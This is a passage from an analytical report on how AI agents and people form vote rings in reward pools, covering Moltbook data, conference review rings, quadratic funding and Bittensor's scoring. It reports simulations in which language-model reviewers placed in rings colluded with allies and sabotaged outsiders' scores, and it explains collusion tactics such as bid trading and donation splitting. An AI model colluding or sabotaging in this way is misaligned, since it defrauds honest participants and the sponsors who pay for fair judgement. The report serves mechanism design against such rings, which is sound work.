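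Conditions on the site also made partnerships unlikely. Until about 1 March, the agents' checklist did not include looking for replies to their own posts, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues add that agents kept no memory between sessions, but 10a Labs describes a memory file meant to provide continuity, so some probably did. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had stopped acting more than two days before the study ended. An agent has little opportunity to return a vote if it doesn't check who supported it, may not remember, and will probably never meet the supporter again. In Hota and Jokinen's experiment, by contrast, small groups met in every round and could see all the earlier votes.

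A reward pool that pays out would change several of these conditions. Its agents would have a reason to check their results, their owners would have a reason to keep them running, and votes would be worth money. Low reciprocity on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave in such a pool.

### New instructions, a new owner and later data

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes between 31 January and about 1 March. None limited votes. The first allowed each agent 100 comments a day, but the four farm accounts averaged almost 30,000 each on 5 February, so nobody can have been enforcing the limit on them. A cap on new agents, introduced on 8 February, worked better and reduced their first-day activity by 88%.

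On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a disguised arithmetic problem before a post became visible. The test was meant to confirm that the poster was a machine. It could not show that two accounts had different owners, because one operator's agents can each solve it. In the following week, daily posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 and the share marked as spam from 8.3% to 15.6%. The site had loosened its rules on following at the same time, so the test may not have caused the increase.

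The redesign of about 1 March gave agents instructions to answer replies first and to upvote everything they enjoyed. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents follow an explicit step after ignoring general advice. The evidence is thin for voting, because the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%, and only four days of data followed the change.

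Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research division, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Nearly all published measurements of voting and reciprocity therefore describe the site before the sale.

The latest figures come from a single news outlet, the Brazilian magazine Exame, which collected 24,538 posts through Moltbook's public interface on 1 October for *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). Ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts during the early boom. The site reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which only 214,000 were verified and linked to a person.

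If the sample is representative, agents now keep meeting the same few authors, which makes it easier to form a habit of returning votes. Exame did not measure reciprocity, so the change shows only that an old obstacle to voting rings has become smaller. Someone could repeat the comment analysis on newer data, but testing for vote trading would require records of who voted for whom, which Meta presumably holds.

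## Deciding who may vote on whom

On Steem and Moltbook, any account could vote on any post, so members of a ring could easily vote for each other's work. A sponsor can instead assign voters to the work they judge. Large computer-science conferences, where authors compete for acceptance, already use software to assign reviewers to papers.

Conferences still have rings because reviewers can influence which papers they are assigned. Reviewers bid on papers by marking the submissions they would like to review, and the software combines these bids with an estimate of how well each paper fits each reviewer's expertise. Members of a ring can bid on one another's papers to get assigned to review them.

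### Rings at real conferences

Michael Littman, a computer scientist who has helped organise several large conferences, described one such ring in Communications of the ACM in 2021. The members told each other the titles of their anonymous submissions, hid their conflicts of interest, and bid on each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Those assigned another member's paper gave it a very positive review. Some also sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. Littman based his account on an investigation by the conference's program chairs, but outsiders cannot check it because he did not name the conference.

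Ring members no longer need to know each other. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts in which reviewers look for strangers willing to trade bids and high scores. In August, AAAI (2026), which runs one of the largest AI conferences, told its community that it had evidence suggesting people were trying to arrange such pacts for its next conference.

### A simulated conference

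Researchers rely on simulations because they can't rerun a real conference without its rings. *When Reviews Gate Access*, a preprint by Li and colleagues, simulates 6,660 conferences with agents that follow a numerical decision rule and 90 with language-model agents. In the standard version, 500 numerical agents work in five research areas of 100 for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent can write honest papers, fabricate results or submit nothing. Four reviewers from the same area see each paper's quality with some random error and score it from 1 to 10. The conference accepts the 27% of papers in each area with the highest average scores.

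Li and colleagues tuned the model so that a conference where everyone is honest resembles real ones. In 2021, two committees at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, judged the same papers. They disagreed on 23% of decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In the model, these figures are 27% and 48%.

The researchers then allowed two kinds of dishonest review. A colluding reviewer gives an ally's paper the top score, and a saboteur scores a rival's paper two levels below its honest opinion. The conference audits 1% of dishonest reviews and suspends the reviewers it catches for two rounds. Agents choose the way of reviewing that brings them the most acceptances after allowing for the risk of suspension.

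For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the accepted list and sabotage changed 0.7%. Sabotage did more damage to the scores, lowering their correlation with quality by 0.20, while collusion left that correlation almost unchanged. Rings also make sabotage more worthwhile. Pushing a rival's paper off the list frees a place, but the saboteur cannot choose who gets it. If a saboteur belongs to a ring of five and counts its allies' acceptances as its own, it is about five times as likely to benefit as a lone saboteur, at the same risk.

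### The exposure index

Under random assignment, three numbers determine how often allies review each other. *R* is the number of reviewers per paper, *A* is the number of agents in the pool, and *m* is the number of the author's allies among them. The exposure index is the expected number of allies among the paper's reviewers:

*E* = *Rm* / (*A* − 1).

The denominator is *A* − 1 because authors do not review their own papers. The exact chance that a paper meets at least one ally is

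*P* = 1 − [(*A* − 1 − *m*)/(*A* − 1)] × [(*A* − 2 − *m*)/(*A* − 2)] × … × [(*A* − *R* − *m*)/(*A* − *R*)].

Each of the *R* fractions is the chance that the next reviewer drawn is not an ally. Li and colleagues prove that *P* always lies between two simpler values:

1 − e^(−*E*) ≤ *P* ≤ *E*.

The upper bound holds because the chance of meeting at least one ally cannot exceed the expected number of allies. When *E* is small, the bounds are almost equal, so *P* is about *E*.

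Suppose the sponsor of the weekly vote sends each piece of work to four randomly chosen agents, and every agent must vote for one of the four pieces it receives. For a ring of ten, *R* is 4, *m* is 9 and *A* is 100, so *E* is 36/99, or about 0.36. The exact chance that a ring member receives at least one ally's piece is 32%, which lies between the bounds of 30% and 36%.

Each ring member has a 32% chance of receiving an ally's piece to vote on, so the ten members can give each other only about 3.2 votes a week instead of ten. Honest agents give them about 9.1 more, for a total of 12.3. The ring therefore collects about 123 units, compared with 190 when its members could choose their targets and 100 when everyone votes honestly.

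Assignment also changes which rings are worth forming. When agents choose their targets, pairs do best, with each member gaining 9.8 units a week. Under random assignment, partners rarely get to vote on each other, and each gains about 0.3. Larger rings then do better, with each member gaining 2.3 units in a ring of ten and a peak of about 4.8 in a ring of 37. Li and colleagues found a similar peak, at about 35 members, in a simulated area of 100 reviewers. Separate agents will find a ring that large much harder to organise and hide than a pair.

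One operator with many accounts doesn't have that difficulty. If each of the ten members opens nine more accounts, every account in the ring has 99 allies in a pool of 190. *E* rises to 2.1, and the chance of meeting an ally rises to 95%. Random assignment therefore protects a pool only if the sponsor can limit duplicate accounts.

### Why growth helps random assignment but not bidding

If a ring stays the same size while the pool grows, its exposure falls. The ring of ten has an *E* of 0.36 among 100 agents and 0.0036 among 10,000.

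Li and colleagues simulated a ring of 20 among 10,000 reviewers. Under random assignment, 0.77% of the ring's papers went to an ally for review. An ally's top score changes the decision only when the paper is near the cutoff, as about 31% of boosted papers were. As a result, just 0.243% of the ring's papers were accepted because of an ally's boost.

The pool size that matters is the number of agents who could be assigned to review a given paper. When Li and colleagues enlarged the whole conference to 5,000 agents but kept each area at 100, the results barely changed. A platform with a million agents gets little protection from its size if only 50 of them are eligible to judge a given topic.

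Enlarging the pool also doesn't help if alliances grow with it. In another set of runs, where agents chose their own allies, the share of the accepted list that changed followed a single curve in *E*. Li and colleagues fitted the curve to pools of up to 250 reviewers, and it predicted the results for pools of 500 and 1,000 fairly well. With about 100 allies per agent in a pool of 1,000, *E* was 0.41 and 27% of the list changed.

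Bidding removes the benefit of a large pool. Let π be the chance that the software grants an ally's bid. If it decides on bids before filling the remaining places at random, all *m* allies fail to get the paper through bidding with probability (1 − π)^*m*, so

*P* ≥ 1 − (1 − π)^*m*.

This formula does not include the size of the pool. Among 10,000 reviewers, when 10% of allies' bids were granted, an ally reviewed 86.8% of the 20-member ring's papers, and 42.7% of the ring's papers were accepted because of collusion. When 30% of bids were granted, that share rose to 71.0%. The maximum is about 73%, because about 27% of average papers would be accepted anyway. For a ring of five, the share was 29.2% with 30% of bids granted.

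This model of bidding favours the ring in one respect, because only allies bid and so they don't compete with honest reviewers for the same papers. But a 30% grant rate is not high compared with other simulations. In Xing and Brian's simulation, which includes honest bids, reviewers who simply bid on a partner's paper got it 31% of the time. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small conference with language-model reviewers whose bidding allies already had suitable expertise, and 62% to 64% of the intended assignments were made.

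### The highest safe grant rate

If a sponsor wants to keep the chance of meeting an ally below *x*, rearranging the formula gives a limit on the grant rate:

π ≤ 1 − (1 − *x*)^(1/*m*).

For *x* = 10%, the limit is 0.55% for a ring of 20, about 1.2% for a ring of ten and 2.6% for a ring of five. Staying below the limit may not be enough, because allies can also meet by chance. In the weekly vote, the ring of ten has a 32% chance of this even with no bids, so no grant rate would bring the chance down to 10%.

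A sponsor can enforce such a limit by capping the probability of each assignment, a method Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*. The software gives every pair of reviewer and paper a probability of assignment no higher than a cap *q*, choosing the probabilities that maximize the expected match in expertise and interest. It then draws the assignment at random using those probabilities. Bidding can raise a reviewer's chance of getting a paper to at most *q*. With *m* allies, the chance that any of them gets the paper is at most *mq*, so a cap of *x*/*m* is always low enough.

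The caps that researchers have tested are much looser. On data from ICLR 2018, another machine-learning conference, a cap of 50% preserved 90.8% of the best possible match quality. Jecmen and colleagues also simulated one dishonest reviewer bidding for a target paper. Without a cap, bidding raised the chance that the reviewer with the eighth-best expertise would get the paper from 0% to 100%. The cap reduced that chance to 50%. This helps against a lone cheat but hardly protects against a ring of ten, which has nine chances to get each member's paper.

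A tight cap requires many suitable reviewers. If a paper needs four reviewers and each candidate has at most a 0.55% chance of being assigned to it, the software must spread the assignment over more than 700 candidates, few of whom are likely to know the subject well.

Looser caps seem to lower assignment quality only slightly in practice. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, estimated that randomised assignment of 8,450 papers at AAAI's 2022 conference reduced review quality only marginally. They measured quality by reviewers' self-reported expertise and confidence, which may miss some of the loss. AAAI's 2026 conference combined a cap with other safeguards for 22,495 papers. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, report that its first round of assignments kept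 97.2% of the maximum match quality.

Even without bids, assignment is not random, because the software still matches papers to reviewers by comparing texts. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* shows that colluders can exploit this step too. Xing and Brian give examples, such as adding sentences to a paper that resemble the intended reviewer's own work. In their simulation, colluders who combined bids with this kind of manipulation got the target paper up to 86% of the time. An agent that can rewrite its profile and posts in seconds could probably do the same on a platform that matches voters to work by topic.

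### Banning mutual reviews and hiding assignments

AAAI also acts against pairs of reviewers who bid on and then review each other's papers. Its 2026 software penalised such assignments and made none in the first round, where the old method would have made 950. For the 2027 conference, AAAI forbids them in the main rounds and audits any that appear later.

Xing and Brian's results suggest that banning mutual reviews helps only a little. In their simulation, the ban reduced the success rate of a pair's bids from 31% to 26%. It has no effect when only one partner gets the other's paper, and the other can return the favour at a later conference. Three agents can also review each other in a circle, which contains no mutual pair. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies assignments that rule out longer circles too, but a ring can always use a circle longer than the limit.

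Xing and Brian point out that randomised assignment may also make collusion harder to sustain. In their model, a reviewer loses by writing an inflated review once the assignment is fixed, and gains nothing from it, so strangers keep a bargain only if they expect to deal with each other again and can catch cheats. Randomisation can make cheats harder to catch, because a partner that does not get the agreed paper may have been unlucky or may never have bid for it.

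Without randomisation, the most sophisticated colluders in the simulation got the target paper 67% of the time. Three misses in a row would happen by bad luck only 3.5% of the time, so a partner could treat them as cheating. Randomisation cut the success rate to 31%, and at that rate only a run of seven or more misses would happen by bad luck less than 10% of the time. Under the costs Xing and Brian assumed, the threat of ending the deal deters cheating only if the partner would end it after at most five misses, so the strangers cannot enforce their deal.

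Nobody has measured those costs, so the exact numbers mean little. The argument also depends on secrecy, so a sponsor should keep assignments private. If a platform publishes who could have voted for what, partners can easily check on each other. Secrecy doesn't help against a single operator who runs all of a ring's accounts, because that operator knows every assignment.

### Why the overall damage can look small

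In other simulations, rings did little harm to a conference as a whole. Zhou and colleagues compared honest and collusive versions of a conference with 100 papers and 140 reviewers. In one collusive version, about half of the reviewers who were also authors belonged to rings of two or three. The share of target papers that reached at least one ally rose from about 28% to at least 72%, and allies scored them about two points higher than honest reviewers did. But with or without rings, between 22 and 23 of the 30 best papers ranked in the top 30 by review score.

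With one or two allies among 140 reviewers and three reviews per paper, random assignment would give only about 2% to 4% of papers an allied reviewer. Even the honest rate under expertise matching, 28%, is far higher.

Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. Two reviewers who traded favours raised their papers' chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers colluded in the most effective way, they displaced 70 honest papers from the roughly 1,500 accepted. The average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, because both the displaced papers and their replacements were near the cutoff.

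These results are compatible with the large gains that Li and colleagues found for ring members, because the studies measure different things. In Li and colleagues' model too, the total value of accepted papers fell by only about 0.2% when small rings held 20% of each area under random assignment. The simulations do differ in how much members gain. In Xing and Brian's simulation, the best ring size raised acceptance by 4.8 percentage points, far less than the 29.2% of papers that Li and colleagues' ring of five won through bidding. Li and colleagues' colluders always gave allies the top score and faced no rival bids, which probably explains part of the difference.

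A sponsor who monitors only average quality could therefore miss a ring completely. A ring can also do harm in more cases when the pool pays for every vote. At a conference, a dishonest review of a hopeless paper usually changes nothing, but in the weekly vote every ally's vote is worth 10 units, however poor the work.

### What language-model reviewers did

Li and colleagues used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash in their language-model conferences, cited earlier as evidence that agents will keep a pact. Reviewers in these conferences could also sabotage outsiders. In one version, every author could submit the same number of papers. In another, authors with better past scores could submit more, which gave reviewers an extra reason to lower a rival's score. The table shows how often reviewers marked down an outsider's paper when they had the chance.

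| Model and conditions | Ring members | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, equal limits | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek, limits based on past scores | 80% | 20% |
| Qwen, equal limits | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen, limits based on past scores | 32% | 11% |
| DeepSeek, equal limits, own papers only | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen, equal limits, own papers only | 26% | 15% |

In the first four rows, Li and colleagues told ring members to maximise the whole ring's acceptances, which gave them a reason to sabotage outsiders. In the last two rows, they told members to count only their own papers. The gap between members and other reviewers shrank, but 44% of it remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. Numerical agents with the same selfish goal sabotaged no more often inside rings than outside.

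Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to in-group bias, which other researchers have found in language models. The wording of the prompt could also explain it. Ring members still read that they belonged to an informal alliance, and they saw their allies' submissions, which may have made cheating seem like part of the game. The prompt also stated the risk of an audit and listed the dishonest scores as permitted options, so no agent had to come up with sabotage on its own.

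The findings also call for caution because each condition had only five runs, and Li and colleagues leave tests of other wordings to future work. The Qwen agents acting as authors tried to exceed their budget or submission limit in at least half of their decisions, so they may not have understood the rules well. The result is still a warning that telling agents they are allies may be enough to make them treat outsiders worse, even if their stated goal is individual.

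DeepSeek agents were choosier when they could pick their own allies. They accepted about a fifth of the alliances that others proposed and ended up with about two allies each, though the researchers had again given them the option to form alliances.

### Restricting who may vote at all

A sponsor might also restrict voting to agents with a good record. The ICLR 2027 conference will count only authors with accepted papers at major venues as qualified reviewers. Such a rule makes new accounts less useful to a ring, but it gives established agents power over newcomers.

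Li and colleagues simulated a similar rule. When everyone was honest, agents that started out eligible had 0.285 papers accepted per round and the rest had 0.282. When sabotage was possible, the figures were 0.316 and 0.287. When eligibility lasted five rounds after an acceptance, ring members kept it 77% of the time, compared with 63% for others. A ring whose members become eligible early can therefore use the rule to stay eligible. Basing eligibility on something other than votes, such as work that the sponsor has checked, would weaken this feedback loop.

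### What assignment costs an open platform

None of these studies tested assignment on a platform where voters normally choose what they read, so a designer has to estimate the cost. The most obvious expense is the computing needed for reading. Assigning four readers to each of the 1.3 million Moltbook posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted would have required about 5.2 million readings in 40 days, and many of those posts were automated token commands. A sponsor would need to remove spam first and decide who pays for the readers' computing.

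The sponsor also has to make agents vote. In the weekly vote, ring members that receive no pieces by allies do better by abstaining, because a vote for an outsider reduces the ring's share. Abstaining raises the ring's take from 123 units to about 132. The sponsor can prevent this by fixing the value of each vote at 10 units and keeping the money for uncast votes. Honest agents may still vote without reading, since this rule doesn't reward them for judging well.

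Four assigned votes also measure quality only roughly. In Li and colleagues' honest conferences, a second set of four reviewers would have changed 27% of the decisions. An open vote can draw on many more readers, who have at least chosen the topic. The platform can also learn from their choices what its users want to see, which it can't learn from random assignment.

One compromise is to let agents read and vote freely, and rank the feed by those votes, but pay authors based only on assigned votes. A ring could still push its members' posts up the feed, so the sponsor should hide the ranking and the free votes from assigned voters until they have voted.

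## Choosing a payout rule that discounts coordinated votes

Random assignment keeps ring members from voting on one another's work, but some platforms need to let voters choose what they judge. On those platforms, the pool's sponsor can still reduce the effect of votes on payouts when accounts act together. Any such rule will also discount the votes of some honest voters who happen to agree.

### Two limits on any voting rule

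The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a voting rule uses no lottery, has at least three possible outcomes and lets no single voter dictate the result, some voter will sometimes do better by voting strategically, that is, by misreporting what it prefers. Suppose a prize goes to the post with the most votes, and posts A and B have 40 votes each while post C has five. An agent that likes C best and A least does better by voting for B than for C. Kiayias and colleagues conclude from the theorem that only trivial decentralised systems for ranking posts by votes can be strategy-proof.

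The proportional rule in the weekly vote is strategy-proof only for agents that care solely about their own payout. Members of a ring also care about each other's payouts, and an operator with two accounts cares about the payouts to both.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proved a harsher result in 2008 for systems where anyone can vote under several names. He considered rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, never reward a voter for casting extra votes, and never punish one for taking part. The most responsive rule that meets these conditions picks two candidates at random. If every voter prefers the same one, it wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides. A single dissenting account could therefore force a coin toss between the best post and an empty one.

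Conitzer's result assumes that voters can freely create extra names, so it doesn't apply if a sponsor checks identities or weights votes by stake. Neither theorem measures how much a strategic voter can gain, so a sponsor can still compare rules by how much a ring takes and how much honest voters lose under each.

### Matching funds and the number of donors

Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding, a formula for matching funds, in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). If agent *i* gives *cᵢ* to a project, the project receives

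*F* = (√*c₁* + √*c₂* + … + √*cₙ*)².

The donors supply part of the total, and the sponsor adds the rest as a match. If ten agents give 1 unit each, the total is 10² = 100, so the match is 90. If one agent gives 10 units, the total is (√10)² = 10, so the match is zero.

The formula's theoretical justification is that it leads selfish agents to fund a project until one more unit of funding is worth what it costs. One more unit from agent *i* raises the project's total funding by (√*c₁* + … + √*cₙ*) / √*cᵢ*. A selfish agent keeps giving until that increase is worth one unit to it. At that point, one more unit of funding is worth √*cᵢ* / (√*c₁* + … + √*cₙ*) to agent *i*. These fractions add up to 1 across all the agents, so the last unit of funding is worth one unit to them combined.

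This result depends on donors being selfish and acting separately. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that if even one donor also values another donor's benefit, the project receives too much. When the sponsor's money is limited, the excess reduces the matching funds for other projects.

When every donor gives the same amount, the match grows roughly with the square of the number of donors, so the formula has the same weakness as the squared payout curve. It also depends heavily on identity checks, because an operator can raise its match from 0 to 90 units by splitting a 10-unit donation equally among ten accounts.

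### What two donors can gain by swapping

Separate agents can exploit the formula by backing each other's projects. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) analyses two donors who each have a project and an amount *c* to give. Each project receives *c* if both donors give everything to their own, but (2√(*c*/2))² = 2*c* if both split their money equally between the two projects, provided the sponsor's money doesn't run out.

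This favour costs the donor money, unlike a vote in the weekly example. A donor that keeps all its own money while its partner splits receives (√*c* + √(*c*/2))², or about 2.91*c*, and leaves the partner with 0.5*c*. Two donors who meet only once are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. If they meet every round and a betrayal ends the swap for good, the swap lasts when each donor gives the next round at least 0.48 times the weight of the current one.

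Larger groups can still profit when some members cheat. If *n* donors each plan to split *c* among all *n* projects, but only a fraction α of them do so, a project receives α²*nc*, which is more than *c* whenever α exceeds 1/√*n*. In a ring of ten, each project still gets 1.6*c* if only four members, including its owner, follow the plan.

The same trick works in quadratic voting, where a voter's influence on a project is the square root of the votes it assigns. Optimism, a blockchain network, rewards past work through a programme in which badge-holding voters cannot split their votes among extra wallets. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that two of these voters can still each multiply their influence by √2 if both divide their votes equally between their two favourite projects. By the same arithmetic, ten colluders could multiply theirs by √10,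 or about 3.2, even if the programme checks that they are different people.

### A bound on what each pair can draw

Buterin proposed a discount for such donors in a forum post, *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. It starts from the fact that the match is a sum over pairs of donors. Multiplying out the square gives

(√*c₁* + … + √*cₙ*)² = (*c₁* + … + *cₙ*) + the sum of 2√(*cᵢcⱼ*) over all pairs *i*, *j*.

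The first part is what the donors gave, and the second is the match. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If each agent gives 1 unit, each pair adds 2 units to the match, for a total match of 90 units.

Buterin measures how much two donors act together by their overlap,

*Tᵢⱼ* = the sum of √(*cᵢcⱼ*) over every project in the round,

and multiplies each of their terms in the match by *M* / (*M* + *Tᵢⱼ*), where the sponsor chooses *M*. A smaller *M* gives a stronger discount. If the ten agents have only this one project in common, each pair has an overlap of 1. With *M* = 1, the multiplier is 1/2 and the match falls from 90 to 45.

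The discount puts a ceiling on collusion. Across all projects, a pair's undiscounted terms add up to 2*Tᵢⱼ*, so after the discount the pair draws

2*MTᵢⱼ* / (*M* + *Tᵢⱼ*), which is always less than 2*M*.

A group of *k* colluders contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so together they draw less than *k*(*k* − 1)*M*, however much money they put in.

The ceiling matters most when colluders have a lot of money. Suppose a sponsor has 1,000 units to divide, and nine real projects each have ten donors giving 1 unit. Two colluders then each put 1,000 units into a fake project that will return the money to them. Without the discount, the fake project's match is 2,000 before scaling, and the real projects' matches total 810. After the sponsor scales the matches to fit its budget, the colluders take about 712 of the 1,000 units. With the discount and *M* = 1, they take about 5.

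The discount does nothing against an operator with many small accounts. If 100 accounts give the fake project 1 unit each, the project receives about 924 of the 1,000 units with or without the discount. Each pair of fake donors looks exactly like a pair of honest ones, so the formula halves both. Buterin suggests giving each account its own *M*, with lower values for accounts that have passed weaker identity checks.

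Colluders can also avoid donating to the same project. A reply in the forum thread describes two conspirators who each promote a different fake project to innocent donors. Buterin accepted this risk and doubted that any funding rule could distinguish a project that benefits many people from one that has fooled them.

Another participant asked about people who independently care about climate change and always support the same proposals. Buterin conceded that the new formula discriminates against genuinely strong preferences more than the original did. He defended this by arguing that close-knit groups often have their own ways to cooperate and so need the sponsor's help less. He added that the formula starts afresh in each funding period, so the penalty doesn't build up.

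Buterin's defence is weaker for AI agents that agree because they run the same model, since they may have no way to cooperate. Suppose ten copies each give 1 unit to each of the same ten projects. Each pair of copies then has an overlap of 10, and with *M* = 1 each project draws a match of about 8.2. A project whose ten donors had no other projects in common would draw 45. A voting ring that donated in the same way as the copies would get the same match as they do.

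### Discounting donors from the same group

Miller and colleagues developed a different discount with Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods. Their rule, connection-oriented quadratic funding, is also known as cluster matching. It pays for agreement between groups of donors instead of agreement between individuals, and works as follows:

1. Put each donor into one or more groups, with weights that add up to 1. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it treated each project's supporters as a group. A donor's weight in a group is the share of its money that went to that project.
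2. To calculate one project's match, take two groups. Add up the weighted donations to the project from members of one group who are not in the other, and do the same in reverse.
3. Multiply the two sums, take the square root, and add twice the result to the match. Repeat for every pair of groups.
4. Scale all the matches to fit the sponsor's budget.

Suppose ten donors each give 1 unit to project A and 1 unit to another project. Under the cluster rule, if they all choose the same second project, the two projects have the same donors and A's match is zero. If they choose ten different second projects, each pair of donors adds 1 unit to A's match, for a total of 45. Ordinary quadratic funding gives A a match of 90 in both cases. Donors who give only to A add nothing to its match under the cluster rule.

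A ring that puts all its money into one project therefore gains nothing from the sponsor, but under the published formula it can still gain by spreading some of that money across other projects. If each of the ten ring members splits its second unit between two projects that no other member supports, A's match returns to 90 before scaling. If each uses three such projects, the match rises to 135. Splitting the money this way costs the ring half of it, unless the ring also owns the other projects. A sponsor that uses this rule should therefore control who can register a project, as Gitcoin does by vetting projects by hand.

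After the cluster rule was introduced in late 2023, Gitcoin ran 38 funding rounds that distributed about $4.5 million. Round managers could choose ordinary quadratic funding, the cluster rule or a blend of the two. They chose the cluster rule or a blend in 32 rounds (84%), which distributed about $4 million (89% of the money).

Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteer round managers. Six complained that ordinary quadratic funding rewarded the most popular projects too heavily, and all eight thought the cluster rule distributed money better. One manager said the rule had helped reduce fraud, or at least the influence of votes from a single source. Another had warned grant applicants not to try to game the system, because the new rule would work against them.

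This is good evidence that sponsors found the rule usable, but weaker evidence that it stopped rings. Miller and colleagues designed the rule themselves and did not compare the number of coordinated donations before and after its introduction. Gitcoin also had other defences against fake accounts. The simulations don't show whether the rule stops rings either, because they test how donors who care about one another affect a single project, with potentially unlimited matching money. In those simulations, the cluster rule produced at least as much total benefit as ordinary quadratic funding, even when the groups only roughly matched who cared about whom.

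The managers also saw drawbacks. One said the rule penalised people who had independently reached the same conclusion after watching projects deliver round after round. Half of the managers worried that people had less reason to take part, since a donation no longer guaranteed a larger match. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* had already described this conflict, calling collusion perhaps the greatest challenge for quadratic funding because preventing it works against building a community.

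### Clipping scores at the median

A pool can instead ignore scores that are much higher than those most other voters give. Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, uses this method to reward AI work. Each of its subnets has its own task. Miners run software to do the task, and validators score the miners. Lui and Sun (2025) report in *Bittensor Protocol* that 41% of a subnet's new tokens go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's creator.

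The scoring rule, which Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* documents, weights each validator by its stake. For each miner, it finds

consensus score = the highest score that validators holding at least κ of the stake gave or exceeded.

κ is usually 0.5, which makes the consensus score the stake-weighted median. The rule lowers any higher score to the consensus score. It then averages each miner's scores, weighted by stake, and pays miners in proportion to their averages.

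Suppose five validators with equal stakes give a miner scores of 0.10, 0.10, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.60, and the last two are colluding with the miner. Validators with 60% of the stake gave at least 0.12, and validators with only 40% gave anything higher. The consensus score is therefore 0.12, and both inflated scores fall to that level. The miner's average drops from 0.284 to 0.112.

Validators also lose money for overrating a miner. Their income depends on "bonds" with the miners they score, and by default the rule removes all of the excess score when it calculates those bonds. The bonds change gradually because each new calculation makes up 10% of the total, so a validator gains little from suddenly changing its scores. A validator that spots a good miner early can build up its bond before others do.

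The clip reduces scores above the consensus but leaves scores below it unchanged. If three of the five validators give an honest miner 0.20 and the two colluders give it zero, the consensus score stays at 0.20, but the zeros lower the average from 0.20 to 0.12. The colluders give up the income they could have earned from that miner, but they may recover it through their own miners, because payouts depend on relative scores.

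### Why an honest majority may not be enough

Bittensor's guarantee assumes that honest validators hold more than half of the stake, but a simple majority is not always enough. Rewards are added to stake, so a minority that earns slightly more than its share each round can eventually become the majority.

Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants, including 64 validators, to see when this would happen. Honest validators started with 60% of the stake. To keep that share, honest miners had to produce 60% of the useful work if validators agreed perfectly on its value, 67% if scores typically varied by a fifth of their average, and 73% if they varied by two-fifths. Bittensor warns that, at the highest level of disagreement, a group with 40% of the stake that does 30% of the useful work can eventually take over.

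Changing κ doesn't solve the problem. A lower value lets smaller groups support inflated scores, but with κ at 0.6, honest validators with less than 60% of the stake have no protection, even if honest miners do all the useful work. These results come from the network's own developers, who assume that honest validators judge the work correctly on average.

The actual distribution of stake may not meet the majority condition. Lui and Sun examined 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025 and found that in more than half of them, under 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake. This somewhat overstates the concentration of voting power, because most wallets belonged to miners, who do not score anyone. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, and their data end just before a major redesign of how Bittensor values subnets. *SoK* (2024), a survey of decentralised AI, also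 reports concerns about collusion among the large validators who at the time divided rewards between subnets.

Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, and find that this raises the number of wallets needed for a majority. But they tested the cap on existing wallets. Once a cap is in force, a large holder can split its tokens among several wallets and regain its full influence, so the cap brings back the Sybil problem that stake weighting was supposed to solve.

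### How validators gamed the median

Paying validators for agreement gives them a reason to predict the consensus instead of judging the work. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators used to read the public scores, calculate the stake-weighted median for each miner and submit that as their own judgement. They did not have to test miners, and they earned more per token than any honest validator because an honest validator sometimes disagrees with the median.

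Copying weakens the protection against voting rings, even though it is not itself a voting ring. If validators with most of the stake copy old scores, the median reflects very few independent judgements. Bad miners then keep their scores for longer, and good new miners take longer to gain recognition.

To deter copying, Bittensor encrypts new scores and reveals them only after a delay. Copiers then have only old scores to work from, so they lose money if the miners' performance has changed but still profit if the ranking hardly changes. Encryption also doesn't stop validators from sharing their scores privately.

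A median also offers no protection if one party holds most of the stake in a subnet. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week* reported that the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, announced in May 2026 that it would block token payments to several kinds of subnet. One target was "self-mining", in which a subnet has no working code and its operators use their stake to direct payments to their own accounts. Steeves said the blocks would be decided case by case and would be temporary, until token holders could take over the job. The announcement suggests that the scoring rule had not stopped self-mining.

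### Using a median in an ordinary pool

A median requires several voters to score the same piece. In the weekly vote, each agent supports one piece out of 99, so almost every piece gets a zero from at least half the agents. Its median score would then be zero, and almost nobody would be paid.

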